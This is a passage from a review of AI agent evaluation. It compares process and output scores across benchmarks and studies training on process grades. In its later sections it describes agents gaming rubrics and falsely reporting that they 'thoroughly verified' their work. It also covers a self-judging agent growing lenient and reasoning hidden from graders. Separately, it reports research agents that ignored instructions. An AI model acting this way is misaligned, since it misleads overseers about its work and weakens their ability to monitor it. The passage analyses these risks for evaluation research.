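A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau is 1 when the process and output scores always rank the agents alike, and 0 when they disagree as often as they agree. Counts of the four combinations of good or bad process and good or bad output are easier to understand, but they depend on where the evaluator sets the pass mark for each score.

All of these measures require process and output scores for the same runs. None of the video, game and visual design benchmarks discussed so far provides both, so most of the evidence on creative work is indirect. The closest to a direct test comes from website design.

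### Turning designs into websites

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) gave agents 33 website designs made in Figma, a design program. The agents had to inspect the design files, export the images, code the pages, preview them and put them online. A human designer had already decided what the pages should look like, so the task calls more for faithful reconstruction than for invention.

For the process score, three judge models read the record of each run and rated four stages from 1 to 5: inspecting the design, extracting its colours and type styles, structuring the components, and checking the build. For the output score, another judge compared screenshots of the pages with the original design on eight criteria, such as layout and colour. A human expert also compared pairs of finished pages without knowing which agent had built them.

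| Agent | Process score | Output score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 3.27 | 4.19 | 55.1% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 3.16 | 3.94 | 56.8% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2.80 | 3.73 | 31.1% |

All three measures put Gemini CLI last, which Gupta and Chandwani consider strong evidence that the process score is useful. But with only three agents, three random rankings would agree on last place one time in nine. Gupta and Chandwani don't report how the process and output scores correlate across individual runs, which would be the most direct measure of the gap.

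The reported agreement between the judge models and the human expert on individual runs was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08 for the output and 0.06 for the process. The averages in the table may be informative, but the scores of a single run are a very weak indication of whether this expert would like the page.

The process scores do show differences that the output scores miss. Gemini CLI's pages scored 0.21 lower than Codex's, well within the margin of error. On extracting colours and type styles, though, Gemini CLI scored 1.66 and Codex 2.64. A good developer stores these values in one file, so that one edit can change a colour throughout the site. A page with the same colour typed into forty places looks identical in a screenshot. This fault is in the delivered code, so a better output grade could catch it. But for a score of 4, the rubric requires the agent to create the file before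 it builds the components, and only the trajectory shows whether it did.

Errors that an agent fixes while working are also hard to see in the result. Gupta and Chandwani used a language model to find 590 errors in 96 runs, and the agents recovered from 415 of them (70.3%). The agents recovered most often when the error message identified the fault. They fixed all 11 build errors and 30 of 33 syntax errors, but only 1 of 6 configuration errors.

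Gupta and Chandwani credit much of this recovery to automatic checks that returned a diagnosis whenever an agent previewed its work. The checks can't be the whole explanation, because Codex had none and still recovered from 74% of its errors, the highest rate of the three agents. Gemini CLI had the lowest rate, 64%, but it was the only agent that put its pages online in every run. Agents can apparently work around many of the errors they don't fix, so a recovery rate is a poor predictor of the result.

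### Does the author of the rubric matter?

The judges first graded 92 of these runs with eight rubrics written by a language model, then with four written by experienced front-end engineers. Average agreement between judges, measured by kappa, rose from 0.46 to 0.60. Gupta and Chandwani call this their central empirical point and credit both the engineers' knowledge of the work and their scoring method. The engineers defined scores by events that a judge could find in the transcript, such as creating the style file before any component, while the model's rubrics used general labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert".

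The comparison can't separate these two causes, and the engineers also wrote half as many rubrics. A language model told to write four rubrics in terms of observable events might have done as well as the engineers, but the study didn't test this.

Although the judges agreed better with each other on process, their process scores barely agreed with the human expert's judgments (kappa of 0.06). The expert judged finished pages while the process judges read transcripts, so they didn't have to agree. Still, the low agreement makes the process score a poor substitute for the expert's opinion.

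### From intermediate work to the final package

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for each of 77 runs, which lets us count rank changes. Seven agents each worked on 11 professional projects, which have 150 subtasks in total and include a refinancing, an audit, a set of legal contracts and a review of a home's interior design. New documents and client feedback arrive as the agent works, and it has to build on its own earlier files, including any mistakes in them.

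After each subtask, a judge model grades the files that the agent has submitted. At the end, it grades the final package. If project $p$ has $T_p$ subtasks, the two scores are

$$\text{Process}_p = \frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p} S(D_{p,t}, R_{p,t}), \qquad \text{Final}_p = S(D_p, R_p^{\text{final}}),$$

where $D_{p,t}$ is the set of files submitted after subtask $t$, $R_{p,t}$ is the rubric for that subtask, and $S$ converts the judge's verdicts into a score from 0 to 100. The final rubric covers the individual files, the consistency between them, and whether the client could use the package as a whole. Its criteria have weights. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the judge finds that criterion $i$ applies and 0 otherwise. The final score is then

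$$100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i \max(w_i, 0)},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 100. Criteria with negative weights describe faults and deduct points, and certain fatal faults set the whole score to zero.

DeliverBench treats process as a series of intermediate deliverables, like the storyboard in the trailer task. It therefore compares earlier deliverables with the final one, and doesn't measure whether the agent's individual actions were sensible.

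| System | Process score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 |

Every system scored lower on the final package than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points, and so did 69 of the 77 individual runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that good work on subtasks doesn't add up to a good delivery. But they also note that the two scores cover different versions of the files and different requirements, so some of the drop could come from a harder final rubric. In the website study, by contrast, every agent scored higher on output than on process. These results don't show that agents' output is better than their process on websites and worse on audits.

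Within a project, the system with the higher process score usually delivered the better package. This happened in 178 (77%) of the 231 comparisons between two systems, 21 per project. The order reversed in 51 (22%), and the other two were ties on the final score. Kendall's tau is therefore 0.55. Averaged over all projects, the two scores produce almost the same ranking, with only DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi changing places.

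Choosing the best agent for a particular project by process score is harder. The system with the highest process score produced the best package in only two of the 11 projects and tied for best in one other. In four of the remaining eight, its package scored within 1.3 points of the winner's. Each system tried each project only once, so a repeat could easily change the order.

The four combinations illustrate how much depends on the pass marks. Liu and colleagues use 75 as the pass mark for a final package. With the same mark for the process score, the 77 runs divide as follows:

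| | Final score at least 75 | Final score below 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Process score at least 75 | 9 | 32 |
| Process score below 75 | 1 | 35 |

When each score is split at its own median, to allow for a harder final rubric, about a third of the runs are in the top half on one score but not the other. Of these, 13 are in the top half only on process and 13 only on the final package. Agents seem often to do good intermediate work and then fail to deliver, but a median split can't show whether this failure is more common than the reverse, because it always makes the two numbers equal.

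### Why the final packages scored lower

Liu and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of keeping files consistent as a project changes, and their examples are convincing. In a financial review, the client corrected a payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). The agent recorded the new amount in a change note but left the old one in the table it used for its calculations. In the interior design project, the client replaced a dressing table with a chest of drawers, but the agent's final list of decisions still included the dressing table.

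The averages suggest a broader problem. Across systems, scores ranged from 50.9 to 73.0 for agreement between files and from 56.1 to 74.3 for the package as a whole. Scores for single files were lowest, from 38.1 to 65.7, although the criteria for them came from the subtasks. The reused criteria may have been among the harder ones, or files that had been acceptable earlier may have been out of date by the end. Either way, the new requirements for consistency and completeness can't account for most of the drop.

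An average of intermediate scores also penalises mistakes that the agent later fixes. In an investigation of money flows through a supply chain, Claude Opus 5 got zero on the second of 14 subtasks because it hadn't submitted a required workbook. During the third subtask it noticed the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 transactions. Its final package scored 84.1, the best of the seven. The zero still counted towards its process score of 86.4, which would otherwise have been about 93. This penalty is reasonable if the client needed the workbook on time, but not if only the final package mattered.

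The judge agreed with human experts on 446 of 478 criteria (93%), although this check covered only final packages from one system on three projects. The 93% is also not corrected for chance agreement. Liu and colleagues report no comparison of the process scores with human judgments.

The largest gap that Liu and colleagues discuss came from the interior design project, where Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 80.8 on the subtasks but got 45.7 for the package. The agent's job was to review and coordinate an existing design, including its drawings and the client's changing wishes, not to create one. So although the project sounds like the most creative of the 11, it is better evidence of how agents handle changing instructions than of whether they have taste.

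### Students drawing solutions

*CreBench* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2025) rates process as well as product in a creative task, but it describes behavioural logs only for school students, not for the AI-generated solutions in its dataset. In the study, 512 secondary-school students drew solutions to practical problems, such as getting cargo across a river, while software logged their actions on the drawing canvas. Experts then rated each solution on 12 scales covering the idea, the process and the finished drawing.

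Xue and colleagues don't report whether a good creative process predicts a good drawing, though their study could have shown this. They tested how closely models' ratings match the experts'. They trained one model on half the data and tested it on the other half, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' for ideas and 0.72 for process, but only 0.40 for the finished drawings. GPT-4V, an old general model, also matched the experts better on process (0.45) than on the finished drawings (0.28).

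The process was easier to grade, which is surprising because human graders of web tasks agreed less about process than about outcome. The rubric may explain this. To get full marks for preparation, a student has to pause for a while and explore the workspace before drawing. A student who starts at once gets the lowest mark, as does one who never moves or deletes anything. Such behaviour is easy for a model to learn to recognise. The model's highest correlation with the experts, 0.92, was for preparation.

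A student who has thought of a good solution might reasonably draw it straight away without revising it. An agent's pause is even harder to interpret, because it may only mean that a tool was slow. Some of the process scales also grade the finished drawing, for example on whether its parts are well aligned. If the process ratings predicted the product ratings, part of that correlation would come from grading the same features twice.

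### Open-ended research

Research is open-ended because an agent has to choose between ideas when nobody knows in advance which will work. It isn't artistic, though, and experts usually have firmer grounds for rejecting a paper than for disliking a film.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describe what they call "shadow evaluations". Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars for model calls and computing to answer the same questions. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the results in training or found them online. The researchers, who had spent months on these questions, reviewed the agents' papers.

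The agents produced complete papers, and the authors clearly rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues then spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. The AI tools they used to review their drafts flagged many of the problems that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

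These runs had a bad process and a bad outcome, at least by the standards of an experienced researcher. A simple checklist might have scored them higher, because the agents proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments, got reviews and responded to them. But they also ignored explicit instructions about how much time to spend exploring, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be, so they would have lost points on a checklist that covered these rules.

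The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their sceptical views on rapid AI progress could have influenced the study, and say they included collaborators with different views. Some of those collaborators thought the agents' problem was a lack of creativity, and others thought the agents had committed to one approach too early and couldn't make use of criticism.

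METR has also tested models on work that depends on judgment. The results given here are third-hand, from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a November report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

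According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Without the number of designs or the scoring rules, we can conclude only that models are improving at such work but remain weaker at it than at coding. The summary includes no process scores, so we can't tell whether the models worked badly or worked carefully on poor ideas.

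### Do agents lack taste?

Process and output grades could diverge because agents can carry out the steps of a creative job but can't tell which idea is worth pursuing. That could explain why careful work produced a dull film in run A.

The research papers are the best evidence for this explanation. The agents had come up with promising directions but lacked the judgment to keep them. Researchers could see this in the logs, however, so poor judgment produces a gap between the two grades only when the process rubric leaves judgment out. Many rubrics do, because judgment is hard to grade. If an evaluator marked run A's agent down for choosing a plain storyboard over a better one, its process and output scores would move closer together.

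Some gaps come from plain mistakes rather than a lack of taste. The agent that recorded a corrected payment but kept calculating with the old one made a bookkeeping error that any careful reader could find.

An evaluator could test this explanation by asking experts to read trajectories without seeing the finished work and grade only the main creative decisions, such as which idea the agent kept and what it abandoned. If these grades predicted viewers' preferences and a checklist of steps didn't, that would suggest the checklist fails to measure the agent's judgment.

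### Do rubrics reward visible diligence?

A process score may also be high because the agent did things that look careful. In the website study, an agent gets a 4 for checking its build only if it opens a preview and makes at least one correction based on what it sees. An agent whose first version has no faults has nothing to correct, so it gets a 3.

The three agents' scores for this stage were in the opposite order to the expert's preferences:

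| Agent | Runs with a preview | Score for checking the build | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 30 of 30 | 3.45 | 31.1% |
| Claude Code | 30 of 32 | 3.21 | 55.1% |
| Codex | 5 of 34 | 2.97 | 56.8% |

The table shows that an agent can earn the best mark for checking and still produce the least popular pages. In the drawing experiment, too, frequent reviews didn't lead to the best pictures. But the table doesn't show that checking makes a page worse. Codex had no automatic checks after a preview, and GPT-5.2 may have been better at building pages than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top two agents were also practically tied in the expert's comparisons.

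The rubric in this study comes from the same document that contains the agents' working instructions. When Gupta and Chandwani removed the document in a small test with seven matched pairs of runs, the average process score fell by 0.33. Some of that drop was almost inevitable, because the agents no longer knew which steps would earn points. But only two of the seven runs without the document produced a page that could go online, compared with 78 of 96 in the main experiment. This suggests that at least some of the prescribed steps were useful, though the tasks differed and seven runs are very few.

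A good rubric has to separate steps that help from steps that only look careful. To test a criterion, an evaluator can grade the same runs with and without it and compare how well each set of grades predicts blind ratings of the finished work. If the criterion doesn't improve the prediction and is kept only to prevent rare harm, the evaluator should label it a safety rule rather than a measure of quality.

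### Are the outcome grades too noisy?

Random errors in either score make the two look less related than they are. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between runs. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{process}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $R$ is the reliability. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as 0.45. An evaluator could then conclude that good work and good results have little to do with each other, when the real problem is the grading.

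Creative work is especially vulnerable because professionals often disagreed about designs. Gupta and Chandwani also had agents write programs that produce teaching videos with animation and narration. This part of the study is closer to the trailer task, but it has only output scores. The human experts and the judge model agreed on 52% of 275 pairwise video comparisons, and the reported kappa of 0.08 implies that they would agree on about 48% by chance. If the judge's scores were compared with process scores, a low correlation would be very hard to interpret.

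Some of that disagreement was systematic. People preferred Gemini CLI's videos and Codex's equally often, in 34% of comparisons each, while the judge preferred Gemini CLI's in 48% and Codex's in 33%. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge overvalued polished visuals relative to accurate content. More grading by the same judge wouldn't remove this bias.

Noise affects individual runs more than averages over many runs, so it can't explain a gap that persists when each agent has completed dozens of tasks. It could easily explain many of the rank reversals in DeliverBench, where each comparison rests on one run per system. It probably doesn't explain the rejection of both research papers, because the verdict was so clear, though the reviewers may have been biased.

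Noise has the most direct evidence of the three explanations, because the website study measured the disagreement on the same runs it scored. There is also good evidence that some rubrics reward visible diligence, but little evidence of how much this inflates process scores. The case for a lack of taste or judgment rests on very few runs, mostly on research tasks. All three explanations could apply to the same trailer. An evaluator can first reduce noise by having several people grade each film more than once, then see how much of the gap remains.

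### Recording how creative work develops

None of these tests is possible if the harness keeps only the final file. In *JarvisHub*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that creative agents should leave a much fuller record. Their harness stores a project on a canvas that both the user and the agent can edit. Each prompt, reference picture, draft, rejected version and comment is a separate item, and links between items show, for example, which picture the agent used to make a clip. The harness also records the state of the canvas before and after each action.

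Lin and colleagues point out that several results may be acceptable in a creative task, and that a fragile or incorrect process can still produce an attractive one. An imperfect result may in turn contain drafts that are worth saving. They list failures that the final work may hide:

- The agent ignores the reference pictures that the user supplied.
- It loses a choice that the user had already accepted.
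- It overwrites a useful alternative.
- It generates the whole work again when only one part needed repair.

Graders can check most of these without deciding whether the film is good. For example, if the user has approved a character's design, graders can see whether the agent kept it in later shots. Such checks avoid much of the disagreement over taste and reveal more about the work than a count of previews or revisions.

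Lin and colleagues demonstrate the harness on a short drama, a photography website and a set of lecture slides, without publishing scores. Their examples show that such a record is possible, but not that agents with one make better films or that graders who read it give more reliable marks.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, which reviews 230 systems and 29 benchmarks. They focus on agents that inspect intermediate results and change their later work in response. A record connecting requirements, actions, versions and checks helps locate a fault, so the agent can repair that part and leave the rest alone. They also warn that a check can go out of date when the work changes. If an agent recuts a film after checking the sound, the earlier check no longer proves that the sound matches the picture.

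Wang and colleagues add that a judge model may provide little independent evidence if it shares the preferences or blind spots of the model that made the work. A full record partly helps, because people or simple programs can check some of the facts in it. In run B, for instance, a link from each section of the trailer to its source would have shown that the last 20 seconds came from a stock clip, regardless of the judge's grade.

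## What happens when agents are trained on process grades?

A record of where a run went wrong can also help train the agent that produced it. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. If the only reward is a pass or a fail, all the steps in a 200-step trailer run get the same grade. Training then makes every step more likely after a pass, including the pointless ones, and less likely after a fail, including the correct ones. Fan and colleagues found that most steps in the failed runs of one benchmark were correct.

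The two training methods below both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. With pass-or-fail rewards, the agent learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails or every attempt passes, because no attempt scores better or worse than the average. This is true even if one passing attempt took twice as many steps as another.

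### Ranking runs with the same result

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use process grades to rank such runs. They work at the phone maker vivo and train agents to fix bugs in software projects. For each bug, a language model writes a rubric that covers which files and functions the agent should change, what kind of change it should make, whether it avoids repeating useless tests, and how many steps it should need. A second model scores the finished run. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the run satisfies it to a degree $q_k$ between 0 and 1, the process score is

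$$s = w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + \dots + w_K q_K.$$

The reward combines this score with the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the run fails the tests,} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if it passes,} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.75$, for example, two failed runs with process scores of 0.8 and 0.2 get rewards of 0.20 and 0.05. The agent can learn from the better one, but no failed run can get more than 0.25 and no passing run can get less than 0.75.

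This protects the test result only when some attempts pass and others fail. If they all pass, GRPO divides by the small spread in their rewards, so differences in process score become the entire training signal and some correct runs become less likely. A rubric that prescribes a route could therefore discourage a correct fix made in a file it doesn't list.

Han and colleagues tested two small models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The figures are the percentages of issues that each model resolved:

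| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on test results | Trained on test results and process scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8 | 36.2 | 38.9 |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

The process scores added 2.7 and 2.4 percentage points, or about 12 to 14 issues, so chance could explain part of the gain. When trained on test results alone, the smaller model did slightly worse than before training.

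The scoring model had learned partly from pairs of runs in which one passed the tests and the other failed, so its process score is also a prediction of the outcome, and apparently a useful one. When Han and colleagues used the model during a run to choose between possible next actions, the larger agent's success rate rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts in parallel instead gave a success rate of 69.9% and took about three times as many actions in the test environment.

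### Giving credit to single steps

SWE-TRACE still gives the whole run one reward. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, divide the credit between steps, and they train without any test results. Their agent works in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps. For each task it makes six attempts, which the method grades as follows:

1. A judge model, GPT-5.4, writes criteria from the request, then adds more after reading each attempt.
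2. It marks each criterion as passed (+1), failed (−1) or not applicable (0) for every attempt, and names the steps responsible.
3. The method drops any criterion that no attempt failed, because it can't separate the attempts.
4. If an attempt passes $p$ of the remaining criteria and fails $f$, its reward is

$$R = \frac{p - f}{p + f},$$

or 0 if no criterion applies.

In one task, the user wants to follow every artist who has an indie song in any of the user's playlists. The criteria include whether the agent identified the indie songs correctly and looked only at the user's own playlists.

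An untested criterion must earn nothing, or the agent would get credit for things it never did. Suppose an agent passes two criteria and fails three, for a reward of (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2. Five other criteria concern how it handles errors that never occurred, such as a failed download. If these counted as passes, the reward would be (7 − 3)/10 = +0.4, even though the agent failed more of the tested criteria than it passed. An agent could then raise its reward by attempting less and leaving more criteria untested.

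A zero doesn't remove this incentive completely. An agent that never renders its trailer can't fail a criterion about flickering shadows, so the rubric also needs a criterion that requires a finished video. The judge's instructions help by telling it to give a fail when unsure whether a criterion applies.

The judge's references to steps determine how the credit is divided among them. If the judge cites step $j$ for $p_j$ passed criteria and $f_j$ failed criteria, the step's quality is $Q_j = p_j/(p_j + f_j)$. Each step's share of the credit is proportional to $Q_j$ when the attempt's advantage is positive. When the advantage is negative, the share is proportional to $1 - Q_j$, so training discourages the worst steps most. A step's length doesn't affect its share, so an agent gains nothing by padding a step.

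Gandhi and colleagues give the details of one real attempt:

| Step | Passed criteria citing it | Failed criteria citing it | Quality | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 (average) | 14% |

This attempt failed three of its five criteria, but training still reinforced it because its group's average score was lower. Steps 1 and 2 got the most credit on weak evidence, since only one broad criterion cited them. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's improvement after training doesn't prove the credit went to the right steps.

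The agent, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on 90 AppWorld tasks. The table shows its success rates on new tasks, in percent. The agent did not train on the banking tasks, which come from τ-bench.

| Training | AppWorld | AppWorld, harder set | τ-bench banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| GRPO with test results | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric, no credit for single steps | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
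| DRACO, judged by GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| DRACO, judged by the agent itself | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

On the main AppWorld set, DRACO scored 15.9 points higher than the untrained agent and 5.3 points higher than the agent trained on test results. Some of the improvement doesn't depend on good grades, because even random rewards raised the success rate to 74.0%. DRACO's lead over the agent trained on test results also depends heavily on a strong judge, and shrinks to 1.1 points when the agent judges itself. Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

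Training mainly made the agent more reliable. The share of tasks it solved on all three test attempts rose from 47.6% to 72.8%, while the share it solved at least once rose by only 3.9 points.

### Choosing runs to imitate

Developers can also use process grades to choose which finished runs a model learns to imitate during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on other benchmarks and scored them with ClawTrack's process grader. About 7,200 had a correct result and a process score of at least 0.65. The researchers fine-tuned three Qwen models on the 5,000 of these with the highest process scores. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 5,000 randomly chosen runs with correct results.

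| Model | Tasks passed: no fine-tuning | Random runs | Best process scores | Average task score: random runs | Best process scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 26 | 34 | 44 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| 30 billion | 44 | 57 | 73 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| 80 billion | 52 | 67 | 86 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

Wu and colleagues report gains of 10, 16 and 19 in Pass@3, which counts a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. They give no unit, but the gains are almost certainly numbers of tasks out of 229, or about 4 to 8 percentage points. If they were percentage points, the largest fine-tuned model would have passed 86% of the tasks, well above Claude Opus 4.7's 76.4%, despite its much lower average scores.

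To pass a task, a model also needs a good process score from the same grader that chose its training examples, so some gain was likely even if the work hadn't improved. The task scores rose too, so this explains only part of the result. The top-scoring runs may also have differed from the random ones in other ways, for example by coming more often from the strongest of the three models or from WildClawBench, which supplied some of the training runs and some of the tasks that Wu and colleagues adapted for ClawTrack. Comparing sets matched by model and source would show how much the process grade contributed.

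Choosing examples in this way leaves relatively little room for gaming, because the models that produced the runs were not being trained to score well with the grader. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent produces new attempts throughout training and learns to do whatever scores well.

### Learning to look careful

An agent rewarded for looking careful may learn to look careful without doing careful work. In the trailer task, it could open many frames without repairing anything, then report that it had "thoroughly verified" the film. Judge models already tend to accept confident reports, and reinforcement learning would make those reports more common if they raised the score.

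Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this kind of training can go wrong. First, the training judge may give credit for a criterion that better judges say the model didn't meet, as when an agent claims to have inspected its film but never opened a frame. A stricter judge can fix that. Second, the rubric itself may favour worse work. If it gives points for every inspection, an agent can earn them by inspecting 400 frames and changing nothing. A stricter judge would still award those points, so someone has to change the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues studied answers to medical and scientific questions, not agents' runs, but both problems could affect a process rubric.

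*Rubric Dropout* (Scale Labs, September 2026) reports that the training judge's scores can keep rising while true quality falls. It proposes a one-line change to the training method that reduces the problem and adds almost no overhead. The idea comes from dropout in neural networks, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. The equivalent for a rubric would be to leave out random criteria at each training step, so that the agent can't rely on satisfying a few easy ones. This seems unlikely to help much if most of the criteria reward visible care, because needless checks would still earn credit under the remaining criteria.

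SWE-TRACE and DRACO don't seem to have taught their agents to make needless checks. Adding process scores to the test results made SWE-TRACE's agents generate about 10% less text. DRACO's agent went from 18.7 to 14.7 turns per AppWorld task while solving more tasks. SWE-TRACE's rubrics count excessive steps as a fault, and DRACO instructs the judge not to write criteria for "good process" without a clear link to results. A rubric without such limits could have had the opposite effect.

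DRACO's experiments also show that training on process grades can reduce faults that a test of the final result would probably miss. The untrained agent printed passwords or other secrets in about 82% of its runs. The fixed rubric included a criterion for this, which was among those that improved most early in training.

But agents soon have little left to learn from a fixed rubric. After about 25 training steps, they passed around 95% of its criteria, so their attempts received nearly identical rewards. Under DRACO's new criteria for each task, about 27% of verdicts were still fails, compared with 5.5% under the fixed rubric. Changing the criteria may also make them harder to game, although an agent could still learn a particular judge's preferences.

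Another risk is that an agent can become a more lenient judge of its own work as it trains. Gandhi and colleagues gave successive versions of the agent the same runs and criteria that GPT-5.4 had judged. Of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as failed, the agent passed 22% in the first quarter of training and 35% in the last. Its verdicts didn't affect its reward in this test, so it wasn't learning to give itself points. The remaining faults may have become harder to spot. Because of this leniency, a criterion in the self-judged version of DRACO counts as passed only if the agent passes it three times.

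AppWorld has hidden tests, so Gandhi and colleagues could confirm that agents with better process grades also completed more tasks. Creative work has no such tests, so training without test results is most attractive there, but developers would also find it hardest to notice that an agent had learned only to look careful. To check, they would need people to compare trailers the agent made before and after training, without seeing the process scores.

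### Grading actions and grading reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a chain of thought that users often don't see. A process grade can cover only the agent's actions or include this reasoning as well.

Actions leave evidence outside the agent's own account, such as the harness's record of which frames it opened. Reasoning is only text, and an agent can write "I should check this carefully" with almost no effort. Punishing bad reasoning may also teach an agent to hide it. If a grader deducts points whenever an agent writes that it plans to fill a gap with stock footage, the agent may stop using stock footage, or it may keep using it and stop writing down the plan. In the second case, developers would lose one of their best ways to find out what it was doing.

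In September 2026 OpenAI said it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. The graders then can't reward reasoning that merely sounds careful, or teach the model to conceal a bad plan. Hiding the chain of thought may not protect it completely, because the same model writes the reasoning and chooses the actions, so training that changes one could also change the other.

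The methods in this section don't all separate the agent's reasoning from its actions. SWE-TRACE defines a run as a sequence of actions and observations. ClawTrack's records also include the agent's thoughts at each turn, and DRACO's judge reads the agent's output text, which mixes reasoning with tool calls. These thoughts may be brief working notes rather than a full chain of thought, but giving credit for them still encourages the agent to write thoughts that score well.

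A grader that can't see an agent's chain of thought knows less about why the agent acted, such as whether run B's agent forgot about the stock clip or decided to hide it. Developers who want to know can read the chain of thought separately and keep their judgment of it out of the reward.
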